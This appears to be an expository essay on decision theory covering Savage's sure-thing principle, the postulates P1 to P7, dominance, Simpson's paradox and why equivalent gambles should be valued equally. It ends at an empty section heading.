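# The sure-thing principle and Allais' absolute preference as grounds for indifference between equivalent gambles

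## What it means for two gambles to be equivalent

Decision theorists usually call two gambles equivalent when both offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. For example, a bet that pays 100 euros if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is equivalent to a bet that pays 100 euros on tails and nothing on heads. Most decision theorists think that a rational agent should value equivalent gambles equally. Meacham writes in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that this looks like a "Moorean fact", a truth so evident that any argument against it would be more doubtful than the truth itself. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, calls the idea widely accepted but notes two objections to it, one based on outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other and the other on infinite values.

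It is less clear why the rule should hold, and two founders of the modern theory of choice started from different assumptions. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, set out to justify expected utility, the theory that an agent should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. *Savage's Theory* (Joyce, 2009) recounts how he derived it from plausible conditions on rational preference. Maurice Allais, a French mining engineer, rejected expected utility. He had taught himself economics during the war, as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988). Both men claimed to describe the rational agent rather than the ordinary one, as *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) documents from the proceedings of a 1952 conference in Paris where they clashed.

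### States, outcomes and gambles

A state is one complete way things may turn out, covering everything that bears on the choice but does not depend on it. A single coin toss has two states, heads and tails, and two tosses have four. An event is a set of states, so "the first toss lands heads" contains two of those four. A partition divides all the states into events that do not overlap.

An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. A gamble, which Savage called an "act", assigns an outcome to every state. Here are three gambles on one toss of a fair coin, with the outcomes in euros.

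| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 100 | 0 | 100 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/2 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 100 | 100 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/2 |
| Raised tails bet | 0 | 110 | 110 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/2 |

The last column gives each gamble's probability distribution, which assigns each outcome the total probability of the states in which the gamble yields it. The heads bet and the tails bet differ in both middle columns but have the same distribution, because the distribution leaves out which state yields the money.

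Savage used the agent's own probabilities, while Allais wanted objective ones where they are available. According to Mongin, Allais meant frequencies by "objective". The difference doesn't matter for a fair coin, since everyone involved would put the chance of heads at one half.

An agent is indifferent between two gambles if each is at least as preferred as the other. This requires more than lacking a preference for either one. Someone who is indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet will take the tails bet as soon as somebody adds one euro to its prize. But someone who cannot decide between a job near her parents and a more interesting job abroad would probably stay undecided if either salary rose by one euro, which suggests that she was never indifferent and has not ranked the jobs at all. The rule about equivalent gambles requires indifference, so an agent who merely fails to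 prefer either bet does not satisfy it.

### Three senses of equivalence

"Equivalent" without qualification will mean "having the same distribution", but people could also use the word for two other relations, and it is easy to switch between these meanings within an argument.

Two gambles are **equivalent state by state** when their outcomes are equally good in every state. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a concert ticket and 100 euros. Then a bet that pays the ticket on heads and nothing on tails is equivalent, state by state, to one that pays 100 euros on heads and nothing on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has no reason to wish for the other bet. This equivalence doesn't depend on the probabilities, so it would also hold for a bent coin.

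Whether two gambles have the same distribution depends on what counts as one outcome. If a ticket and money count as different outcomes, the two bets have different distributions, since one offers an even chance of a ticket and the other an even chance of money. Russell suggests counting equally good outcomes as a single outcome. Any two gambles that are equivalent state by state then also have the same distribution.

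**(b) Event by event.** Two gambles are equivalent event by event when the possibilities can be partitioned into two or more events such that, given each event, the agent is indifferent between what the gambles offer. Suppose the coin is tossed twice. One bet pays 50 if the first toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. Another pays 100 if both tosses land heads and nothing otherwise. The agent likes a sure 50 exactly as much as an even chance of 100.

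The first toss divides the states into two events. Given heads, the agent is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100. Given tails, both bets pay nothing. So the bets are equivalent event by event. They are not equivalent state by state, because the second bet pays 50 more than the first after two heads, and 50 less after heads and then tails. They also have different distributions, since the first gives a 1/2 chance of 50 and the second a 1/4 chance of 100.

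Comparisons of types (a) and (b) differ in how much the agent is supposed to have learned. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, distinguish two readings of "knowing" that an event has occurred. On the first, no uncertainty is left and only a definite outcome remains. On the second, the agent has learned something, for instance that the first toss landed heads, but still faces a gamble. Comparisons of type (a) are made after all uncertainty is resolved, while those of type (b) can be made when some remains. If every event in the partition contains just one state, (b) reduces to (a).

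The partition needs at least two events because with only one, containing every state, "indifferent given each event" would just mean "indifferent", and nobody could use the relation to justify anything.

**(c) The same distribution.** Two gambles are equivalent in this sense when they give every outcome the same probability, whichever states it falls in. The standard example is the heads bet and the tails bet, which are mirror images because exchanging heads and tails turns each into the other. Russell calls such gambles "stochastically equivalent". The states need not concern the same device. For example, a bet that pays 100 if a fair die shows an even number has the same distribution as the heads bet. Meacham, who also mentions coins and dice, finds it hard to see how such a difference could matter to an agent's interests. This is a fair point, but it relies on the lack of any visible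 reason to treat the gambles differently and does not yet derive the rule from anything else.

### Why the mirror-image bets are the hard case

The mirror-image bets satisfy (c) but fail (a) and (b). They fail (a) because, in each state, the bet on that outcome pays 100 euros more than the other, which is the largest difference these prizes allow. They fail (b) because the only way to form two events from two states is to put heads in one and tails in the other, and given either event the agent clearly prefers one of the bets.

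Enriching the set of states with a second toss that affects neither payment does not rescue (b). Given the event that both tosses land the same way, the heads bet pays 100 after two heads and 0 after two tails, and the tails bet does the reverse. These are again mirror-image bets, so the agent can be indifferent between them given that event only if she already accepts the kind of indifference that needed support. Events that make heads and tails unequally likely do not help either, because one of the two bets is then better.

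So an argument for indifference in sense (a) does not carry over to sense (c). It is easy to persuade someone to be indifferent when neither gamble would be better in any state. With the mirror-image bets, however, heads makes one bet better and tails makes the other better. To be indifferent, the agent must think that an advantage of 100 on heads exactly offsets an advantage of 100 on tails. Reasoning about one state at a time cannot establish this, because it does not weigh states against each other. Reasoning event by event also needs a further premise, at least for these bets, since no partition is enough by itself to establish indifference.

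The notation for gambles can hide the question of whether we should be indifferent between equivalent ones. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms for expected utility appeared in 1947, dealt with gambles whose probabilities are given in advance. In the version of their theory that Mongin sets out, a gamble is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. The heads bet and the tails bet then have the same list, (1/2, 1/2), and count as one gamble, so indifference between them is trivial. But an opponent of the rule would reply that the list omits something relevant. Savage's notation avoids this assumption because it represents a gamble as an assignment of outcomes to states, and two different assignments can give each outcome the same probability. It still involves a much weaker assumption, that gambles with the same outcome in every state are a single gamble.

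Expected utility also delivers the indifference, if one is prepared to assume it. Write *b* for the agent's degree of belief in heads and *u* for the value of an outcome. The two bets have equal expected utility when

*b* · *u*(100) + (1 − *b*) · *u*(0) = *b* · *u*(0) + (1 − *b*) · *u*(100),

which rearranges to (2*b* − 1) · (*u*(100) − *u*(0)) = 0. Provided the agent would rather have 100 than nothing, this holds exactly when *b* is 1/2. The derivation is a version of one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. It requires that the agent not care how the coin lands for its own sake, as a gambler with a superstition about heads might.

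In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Ramsey reasoned in the other direction, from an agent's indifference between such bets to a degree of belief of one half. If we follow him and define the belief by the indifference, we cannot then use the equal probabilities as an independent reason for being indifferent. Starting from expected utility would assume the theory that Savage was trying to justify and that Allais rejected.

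### Two kinds of dominance

Both principles are related to dominance, roughly the idea that an agent should prefer a gamble that is better in some way and worse in none. Dominance has two versions, which differ in the same feature that distinguishes (a) from (c).

One gamble statewise dominates another when its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some event that the agent does not treat as practically impossible. The raised tails bet statewise dominates the tails bet, because it pays the same on heads and 10 more on tails. The definition uses an event rather than a single state because, as Baccelli and Hartmann point out, Savage's theory has infinitely many states, and each one alone is negligible.

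One gamble stochastically dominates another when, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of getting something at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. The raised tails bet stochastically dominates the heads bet. Both are certain to pay at least 0 and have a 1/2 chance of paying at least 100, but the raised tails bet also has a 1/2 chance of paying at least 110, while the heads bet has no chance of paying that much. The raised tails bet does not statewise dominate the heads bet, because on heads it pays nothing and the heads bet pays 100.

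Most people would still choose the raised tails bet, and Russell uses an example about playing cards to explain how to derive this preference. The raised tails bet is better than the tails bet by statewise dominance, and the tails bet is exactly as good as the heads bet by the rule that gambles with the same distribution are equally good. So the raised tails bet is better than the heads bet. When all outcomes can be ranked on one scale, as sums of money can, stochastic dominance amounts to statewise dominance combined with that rule.

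This makes it risky to appeal to stochastic dominance in support of the rule. The heads bet and the tails bet each dominate the other if dominance doesn't require a higher chance somewhere. If this weak dominance makes a gamble at least as good, indifference follows immediately, but only because the principle already contained it. If dominance does require a higher chance somewhere, neither bet dominates the other. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues for a narrower principle, which he treats as a basic condition of rationality: when two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act with the higher chance of the preferred outcome. This principle has the same limit, because the mirror-image bets give the preferred outcome the same chance.

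Statewise dominance compares the outcomes of gambles in each state without using probabilities, whereas stochastic dominance compares the probabilities of outcomes without reference to states. Mongin notes that Allais' statement of absolute preference does not separate the two, so it matters a good deal which one we read into it. Savage's sure-thing principle is stated in terms of events, and the mirror-image bets are not equivalent event by event. Which principle, if any, requires us to value equivalent gambles equally?

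## The sure-thing principle: reasoning event by event

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) introduces the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. The appeal of the purchase depends partly on the next presidential election. The businessman asks whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican candidate was going to win, and decides that he would. He asks the same about the Democratic candidate and reaches the same answer. So he decides to buy, although he doesn't know who will win.

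Savage admitted that people can seldom settle a decision this way. But apart from the assumption that an agent can rank all gambles, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". His more careful statement concerns two gambles, *f* and *g*, and an event *B*. If the agent would not prefer *f* to *g* knowing that *B* occurs, and would not prefer *f* to *g* knowing that it doesn't, then she does not prefer *f* to *g*. If she would also definitely prefer *g* in one of the two cases, and does not regard that case as virtually impossible, then she definitely prefers *g*.

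The first part already covers indifference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g* both if *B* occurs and if it doesn't. Then she would not prefer *f* in either case, so she does not prefer *f* now. By the same reasoning, she does not prefer *g* now. This makes her indifferent only because Savage assumes that she can rank any two gambles.

### From the informal principle to P2 and P3

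Savage treated the principle as a loose idea that suggests formal postulates, not as a postulate itself. His theory has states, outcomes and preferences between gambles, but no terms for knowing that an event occurs or for regarding it as virtually impossible. He thought the principle would be mathematically useless without further postulates to govern such terms. He therefore looked for a way to express "would prefer *g* if she knew that *B* occurs" through the agent's current preferences.

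He started from the thought that someone who knows that *B* occurs has no reason to care what the gambles would have paid otherwise. We can therefore change both gambles outside *B* until they agree there, and see which one the agent prefers after the change. This test gives a definite answer only if it doesn't matter which shared outcomes we fill in, and P2 is the assumption that it doesn't. Write *fEh* for the gamble that has the outcomes of *f* on the event *E* and those of *h* everywhere else, and ≽ for "is at least as preferred as". Then P2 is the condition that, for all gambles *f*, *g*, *h* and *h′* and every event *E*,

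*fEh* ≽ *gEh* if and only if *fEh′* ≽ *gEh′*.

If two gambles have the same outcomes outside the event *E*, replacing those shared outcomes with other shared outcomes never changes how the agent ranks the gambles. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a race between three horses.

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 100 | 0 | 0 |
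| *g* | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| *f′* | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *g′* | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The bets *f* and *g* both pay nothing if horse C wins, while *f′* and *g′* both pay 100 in that case. The two pairs are otherwise alike. According to P2, anyone who prefers betting on A to betting on B must also prefer betting on "A or C" to betting on "B or C".

P2 let Savage define preference *given* an event. The agent prefers *g* to *f* given *E* if she prefers *gEh* to *fEh*, whatever *h* is. He also checked that this definition fits the ordinary idea of choosing after learning whether *E* occurs. Suppose the agent will learn this before she chooses, and plans in advance for both cases. She has four possible plans, since she can pick *f* or *g* in each case. Savage showed that *g* is at least as preferred as *f* given *E* if and only if some best plan picks *g* for the case where *E* occurs. He also used preference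 to define "virtually impossible" events. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all gambles given that event, so that what they pay there doesn't affect her choices.

P3 concerns single outcomes rather than gambles. For any outcomes *x* and *y*, any gamble *h* and any event *E* that is not null,

*x* ≽ *y* if and only if *xEh* ≽ *yEh*.

The agent should prefer *x* to *y* on *E* if and only if she prefers *x* to *y* for certain. Learning that *E* occurs may change how she ranks gambles, but not outcomes.

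Savage considered an obvious objection to P3. Someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket might prefer the bathing suit, but change her mind on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are outcomes, she violates P3. Savage replied that buying either one is an act, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. The reply works, but it requires descriptions of outcomes to include everything about the circumstances that affects how good the outcomes are.

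### The letter to Samuelson

Savage had used this kind of reasoning before the book. In a 1950 letter, he described two actions, the second of which never has a worse consequence than the first and has a better one in some possible event. He wrote that "any sane preferer" would choose the second. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) draws on this and other letters to recount how Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, changed his mind about expected utility. Samuelson was at first a severe critic and wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in the spring of 1950, but by 1952 he was a firm supporter.

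The note *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), which draws on Moscati's article, credits this sentence with finally persuading Samuelson. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, give a somewhat different account, in which Savage first won Samuelson over with an argument about bookmaking and Samuelson then found a reason of his own that he thought stronger. His reason was that only one of several mutually exclusive events can occur, so an outcome in one cannot make an outcome in another more valuable, whereas a right shoe does make a left shoe more valuable.

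Whichever account is right, Samuelson could have accepted Savage's sentence and still rejected expected utility. The sentence compares the consequences of two actions in each event, so, as Baccelli and Hartmann point out, it falls under P3 rather than P2. The two postulates are logically independent, and some rivals of expected utility satisfy P3 but violate P2. Samuelson's own argument bears directly on P2, because it gives a reason why the shared outcomes should not affect the ranking.

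Savage came closer to P2 in a 1952 article with the economist Milton Friedman. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the derivation there is "not entirely rigorous", partly because an agent can't rank a gamble that she faces only if some event occurs against other gambles until it also has outcomes for when the event doesn't occur. In the book, Savage supplied these by giving the gambles being compared the same outcomes outside the event.

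### Is P2 the principle that the businessman used?

Pawitan and Lee complain that the story doesn't fit the postulate. The businessman compares two options, buying and not buying, while P2 involves four gambles. They think the story better illustrates dominance, since one option is better in every case.

Baccelli and Hartmann's main result largely answers this. They prove that P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition, assuming that the agent's ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose we divide the states into finitely many events and, for each event, compare *f* with *g* after replacing their outcomes outside that event with those of the same gamble *h*. The condition says that if *f* is at least as preferred as *g* in every comparison, then it is at least as preferred overall, and if it is also strictly preferred in at least one, then it is strictly preferred overall.

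This condition implies P2. Suppose the agent reasons this way and finds *fEh* at least as good as *gEh*. On *E*, *fEh′* and *gEh′* differ just as *f* and *g* do, and she has already made that comparison with *h* as the filler. Outside *E*, they are identical. So she must find *fEh′* at least as good as *gEh′*, as P2 requires. The two extra gambles that bothered Pawitan and Lee serve to express what the businessman would prefer if he knew who was going to win.

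P3, too, is equivalent to a dominance condition, essentially statewise dominance, which compares outcomes after all uncertainty is resolved. Savage proved this equivalence using P2, but Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 isn't needed.

They then combine P2 and P3 into one condition, which holds exactly when both do. It lets the agent use either kind of comparison for each event. Suppose the businessman's election has a third candidate, an Independent. Buying has the better outcome if the Republican or the Independent wins, and not buying has the better outcome if the Democrat wins. The businessman may still have a preference about the Democrat and the Independent taken together. Suppose he would rather buy than not if some other venture settled what he gets under the Republican, whether or not he buys. The combined condition lets him put this preference together with his comparison of outcomes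 under the Republican and conclude that he should buy. He could not reach this conclusion from P2 or P3 alone.

Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that P2 is strictly stronger than the principle Savage first described. Liu takes "*f* is at least as preferred as *g* given *E*" to mean that *fEh* ≽ *gEh* for every filler *h*, and states the principle with that definition. P2 then implies the principle, but an agent can satisfy the principle and violate P2. Liu's counterexample has two events and two outcomes. It can be illustrated with a traveller who likes knowing what to pack and whose destination depends on a coin toss.

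| Trip | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Certain Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Mixed | Oslo | Rome |
| Mixed | Rome | Oslo |
| Certain Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |

The traveller is indifferent between the two mixed trips and prefers either certain trip to both of them. This violates P2, because she prefers Rome on heads when tails means Rome, but Oslo on heads when tails means Oslo. So there is no city that she weakly prefers to the other on heads under every filler, and the same is true on tails. The condition of Liu's principle therefore never holds for two different trips, and she satisfies the principle only for that reason.

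The two results are compatible, because Baccelli and Hartmann's condition requires the comparisons to hold for one filler and Liu's requires them to hold for all fillers. But I think the businessman's reasoning still constrains the traveller's preferences. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed heads. If she would then want Rome, the principle counts against her preferring certain Oslo to Rome on heads and Oslo on tails. If she would want Oslo, it counts against her preferring certain Rome to Oslo on heads and Rome on tails. If she would be indifferent, it counts against both preferences. This assumes that once she knows the coin landed heads, she no longer cares what tails would have brought, but Savage thought any reasonable reading would include this. So P2 goes beyond the original principle mainly if we define conditional preference by fillers. Liu suggests rebuilding Savage's theory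 from the original principle instead.

### Deriving indifference step by step

Suppose an agent is indifferent between *f* and *g* given *E*, and also given not-*E*. We can turn *f* into *g* in two steps. First we replace the outcomes of *f* on *E* with those of *g*, which produces the intermediate gamble *gEf*. The agent is indifferent between *f* and *gEf*, because they differ only on *E* and she is indifferent between *f* and *g* given *E*. Then we replace the outcomes outside *E* with those of *g*, which produces *g*. She is indifferent between *gEf* and *g*, because they differ only outside *E* and she is indifferent between *f* and *g* given not-*E*. By transitivity, she is indifferent between *f* and *g*.

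Here is a case with numbers. A coin lands twice, and *E* is the event that the first toss is heads. The agent has told us about two indifferences:

- If the first toss is heads, she likes 40 euros for certain exactly as much as 100 on a second heads and nothing on a second tails. Both options pay nothing if the first toss is tails.
- If the first toss is tails, she likes 60 euros for certain exactly as much as 100 on a second heads and 30 on a second tails. Both options pay nothing if the first toss is heads.

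| Gamble | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 40 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| *gEf* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| *g* | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

She is indifferent between gambles that pay (40, 40, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0, 0) in the four columns. P2 lets us replace the shared zeros with 100 and 30, which gives the first two rows of the table, so she is indifferent between *f* and *gEf*. She is also indifferent between (0, 0, 100, 30) and (0, 0, 60, 60). Replacing the shared zeros with 100 and 0 gives the last two rows, so she is indifferent between *gEf* and *g*. Therefore, she is indifferent between *f* and *g*.

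The argument uses only P2, transitivity and her two indifferences. It doesn't use the probability of heads or the average winnings, which for a fair coin would be 52.50 euros for *f* and 55 for *g*.

Someone who rejects P2 would object to the first replacement. Before it, both gambles could leave the agent with nothing, but afterwards *f* guarantees at least 30 euros while *gEf* may still pay nothing. An agent who values a guaranteed minimum could therefore be indifferent at first and then prefer *f*. P2 rules this out. Allais' paradox, discussed in a later section, depends on a similar preference for security.

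The same method works for any finite number of events, with one replacement for each, though infinite partitions raise further problems. The events must not overlap. In *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits this point to Robert Aumann and colleagues. Suppose someone draws 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a bet wins 30 euros on a 2 and loses 20 on a 1 or a 3. The bet gains 5 euros on average given "1 or 2", and also given "2 or 3". Because both cases include the winning number, the bet can gain on average in each and still lose more than 3 euros on average overall.

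### Why the mirror-image bets remain unsettled

The derivation needs indifference given each event, which the mirror-image coin bets do not supply. P2 and P3 do not require indifference by some longer route either, as a simple example shows. An agent could value a gamble by doubling what it pays on heads and adding what it pays on tails. She would then value the heads bet at 200 and the tails bet at 100. She satisfies P2, because a shared outcome adds the same amount to both totals without changing their order. She satisfies P3, because she prefers more money to less whichever way the coin lands.

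She may even agree that the coin is fair. Money may be twice as useful to her after heads, or she may give more weight to heads. P2 and P3 do not mention probabilities, so they cannot exclude her on the ground that the chances are equal.

Fishburn and Wakker describe the general pattern. Take a partition into three or more events that matter to the agent. Given standard assumptions about ordering and continuity, P2 holds exactly when we can represent her preferences by a sum,

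*V*₁(*f*₁) + *V*₂(*f*₂) + … + *V*ₙ(*f*ₙ),

where *f*₁ is what the gamble pays on the first event, and so on. Each event has its own function for turning outcomes into value. Expected utility is the special case in which every one of these functions is the probability of the event multiplied by a single utility function. P2 alone does not give us that special case.

Fishburn and Wakker derive expected utility by also assuming that the agent is indifferent between any two gambles with the same distribution. She must then be indifferent to swapping outcomes among *n* equally probable events. This forces the functions to be the same apart from a constant, and expected utility follows. But this derivation assumes indifference between equivalent gambles, so it cannot justify that indifference. Savage's other postulates, discussed in the next section, offer another route.

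Baccelli and Hartmann split P2 into a basic dominance condition and a condition about conflicts, where one gamble is better on one event and the other is better on another. The condition about conflicts requires the agent to settle such a conflict the same way whatever common amount the two gambles pay on other events. Suppose the organisers may call off the toss, in which case both coin bets pay 20 euros. If the agent prefers the heads bet, she must still prefer it when both bets would pay 500 euros instead. But the condition allows her to favour heads, favour tails or be indifferent.

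### When the choice affects the event

The businessman's choice was unlikely to influence a presidential election. In *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the example so that the election is for mayor and the businessman thinks buying would improve the Democratic candidate's chances. Pearl, who retells the case, adds that the businessman expects this candidate to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Buying may then be a bad idea even if it is the better deal whoever wins, because it makes the disaster more likely.

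The statistician Colin Blyth had already built a guessing game with the same structure in *On Simpson's Paradox and the Sure-Thing Principle* (1972). The game uses data that show Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when we combine the groups. The following figures, invented for illustration, show such a reversal.

| Patients | Mild cases who recovered | Severe cases who recovered | All who recovered |
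|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60 of 80 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64 of 100 |
| Untreated | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |

You can draw patient records at random until you reach a treated patient, or until you reach an untreated one. You win a dollar if that patient recovered. If you knew the patient would be a mild case, you would prefer an untreated one, because your chance of winning would be 90% rather than 75%. If you knew the patient would be a severe case, you would still prefer an untreated one, because your chance would be 30% rather than 20%. By the sure-thing principle, it seems you should prefer an untreated patient even without knowing the severity. But your overall chance of winning is 42% with an untreated patient and 64% with a treated one.

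The principle misleads here because your choice changes how likely a mild case is. The chance is 80% among treated patients and 20% among untreated ones, so the overall chances of winning are

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20% = 64% and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%.

If mild cases were equally likely under both options, the untreated patient would be better off overall, whatever that likelihood was. If half the cases were mild, for example, the figures would be 60% for an untreated patient and 47.5% for a treated one.

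Jeffrey's remedy was to restrict the principle to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks that this excludes too much, and that it is enough if the choice does not *cause* the event to become more or less likely. In Pearl's notation the condition is

*P*(*B* | do(*f*)) = *P*(*B* | do(*g*)),

where "do" marks an act that the agent carries out, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes.

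The table shows the difference between Jeffrey's and Pearl's restrictions if we read it as advice for a patient. Suppose that people with mild cases seek treatment more often, and that nothing else distinguishes the groups. Choosing treatment is then a sign of a mild case, but it doesn't make the case mild. Jeffrey's restriction would bar the patient from using the principle, but Pearl's would allow it. By the principle, the patient should refuse a treatment that lowers the chance of recovery in both mild and severe cases, which is sensible. Someone using the same records to bet on who recovered should still pick a treated patient.

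According to Pearl, Blyth recalled that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl insists that it is one. Savage's denial is right about his formal theory, in which a state cannot depend on what the agent chooses. "The record I end up with is a mild case" does depend on it, so it is not an event in Savage's sense. A proper state would specify both which treated patient and which untreated patient you would reach. In 64% of cases the treated patient would be a mild case and the untreated patient a severe one. You would then prefer the treated patient, with a 75% chance of winning, to the untreated patient, with a 30% chance. Your preference therefore differs between events, and the principle does not imply that you should choose the untreated patient. Pearl is right about the informal version, though, since the businessman's story includes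 no requirement that events be independent of the agent's choice.

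## How Savage derives expected utility and equal value for equal chances

P2 and P3 allow an agent to prefer the heads bet to the tails bet even if she agrees that the coin is fair. Savage added five more postulates, with which he proved that a rational agent is indifferent between gambles with the same distribution and that she maximises expected utility. He proved the indifference before introducing utilities, so the proof doesn't presuppose the theory he was trying to justify, though it does depend on what he meant by "equally probable".

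### The other five postulates

We already have P2, which lets us change the outcomes that two gambles share, and P3, which carries the agent's ranking of outcomes over to every event that is not null. P1, which the earlier derivations used throughout, is the assumption that she can rank any two gambles and that her ranking is transitive. P5 is the assumption that she prefers at least one outcome to another. It excludes only agents who are indifferent among all outcomes, and Savage needed it so that there would be a prize worth betting for.

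P4 concerns such bets. Savage imagined a man who has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. We ask him to pick one and offer him a dollar if it is good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, Savage would conclude that he thinks it more likely to be good. The promise ensures that only the dollar is at stake.

According to P4, his choice of egg should not depend on the size of the prize. Write *xAy* for the gamble that yields *x* on the event *A* and *y* otherwise. Then, for all events *A* and *B*, and all outcomes such that the agent prefers *x* to *y* and *x′* to *y′*,

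*xAy* ≽ *xBy* if and only if *x′Ay′* ≽ *x′By′*.

Savage admitted that someone might switch eggs when the prize rises from a penny to a dollar, because a penny isn't worth much thought. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no time or effort.

P4 excludes some agents whom P2 and P3 allow. Suppose a woman values a gamble on a coin toss by adding up what its payments are worth to her after heads and after tails. Each euro counts as 1 after tails. After heads, the first 100 euros count as 1.2 each and any further euros as 0.1 each. If the prize is 100 euros, she prefers betting on heads (worth 120 to her) to betting on tails (worth 100). If the prize is 300 euros, she prefers tails (worth 300) to heads (worth 140). So we cannot tell from her bets which side she thinks more likely.

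P6 is a continuity assumption. Suppose the agent prefers *f* to *g*, and take any outcome *x*, however good or bad. P6 requires that we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that she would still prefer *f* to *g* if we changed either gamble to yield *x* on any one of them. It follows that no outcome is so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Savage doubted that even death is such an outcome for anyone who would risk crossing the street to greet a friend, though people sometimes talk as if it were.

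P6 also requires a world with many states. If the only states were heads and tails, neither would be improbable enough. Savage thought you could always find small events by tossing a coin of your choice, fair or not, many times, since any particular long sequence of heads and tails is very unlikely. But Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, point out that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies P1 to P5 but may violate P6 simply because her world has too few states. They replace P6 with two weaker conditions that follow from it.

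P7 is needed only for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If the agent finds *f* at least as good as every outcome that *g* could yield, she must find *f* at least as good as *g*. Likewise, if she finds *f* at most as good as every outcome of *g*, she must find *f* at most as good as *g*. Savage also applied both conditions to preferences given any event.

### From bets to probabilities, and from probabilities to utilities

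Savage called *A* at least as probable as *B* for an agent if she finds betting on *A* at least as good as betting on *B* for the same prize. By P4, her preference between the bets doesn't depend on the prize.

This relation has the properties we would expect of "at least as probable as", as Mayo-Wilson (2014) proves step by step in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*. It is transitive because P1 makes preference transitive. Any two events are comparable because P5 supplies a prize and P4 makes the comparison come out the same for all prizes. P2 gives the most important property for arithmetic: if *C* overlaps neither *A* nor *B*, then "*A* or *C*" is at least as probable as "*B* or *C*" exactly when *A* is at least as probable as *B*. In Savage's terms, a consolation prize on *C* should not affect the agent's guess. P3 ensures that no event is less probable than an impossible one.

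To turn the ranking into numbers, we compare an event with pieces of a fine partition, such as the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. Suppose the agent is indifferent about which sequence she bets on. If she would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range. Savage defined the probability as the limit, using partitions that need only be nearly uniform.

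The resulting numbers must match the agent's preferences between bets exactly. Otherwise, the agent could prefer to bet on one of two events with the same number, and equal numbers would not guarantee indifference. P6 excludes this, but Savage mentioned that John Maynard Keynes and Bernard Koopman, who worked on a closely related concept of probability, would object. When a marksman shoots at a wall, an ideal point on the bullet could hit an ideal line on the wall. Koopman would therefore call such a hit more probable than an impossible event, though both have a numerical probability of zero. Savage replied that nobody would distinctly rather stake a gain on the line than on the impossible event, and that the choice of idealisation is a matter of taste.

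The last step is to derive utilities. Savage did this by showing that gambles with known probabilities obey the independence axiom, meaning that mixing two of them with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. He could then follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. Abdellaoui and Wakker use a shorter method. If 100 euros has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the utility of 40 euros is the probability of an event that makes the agent indifferent between 40 euros for certain and a bet that pays 100 euros if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event's probability is 0.6, the utility of 40 euros is 0.6.

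Now take a gamble that pays 40 with probability 1/2, 100 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove that the same rate of exchange holds within every event. So where the gamble pays 40, we can instead let it pay 100 on six tenths of that event and nothing on the rest, and P2 ensures that the other outcomes do not interfere. The new gamble pays 100 with probability

1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 = 0.55

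and otherwise pays nothing. We can turn any gamble with outcomes between these two into a bet on 100 euros in this way. Its chance of winning is the original gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the bet with the better chance.

Savage's theorem puts this together. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P6. Then there is a probability *P* for events and a utility *u* for outcomes such that she ranks all gambles with finitely many outcomes by

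*P*(*E*₁) · *u*(*x*₁) + *P*(*E*₂) · *u*(*x*₂) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ) · *u*(*x*ₙ),

where the gamble yields *x*₁ on *E*₁, *x*₂ on *E*₂, and so on. Only one probability will do. The utilities are unique once we have chosen a zero and a unit, as with a scale of temperature. P7 extends the result to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, provided that their utilities stay within some bounds. Abdellaoui and Wakker mention a 2020 proof by Hartmann that P3 is redundant once such gambles and P7 are included.

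### Swapping outcomes between equally probable events

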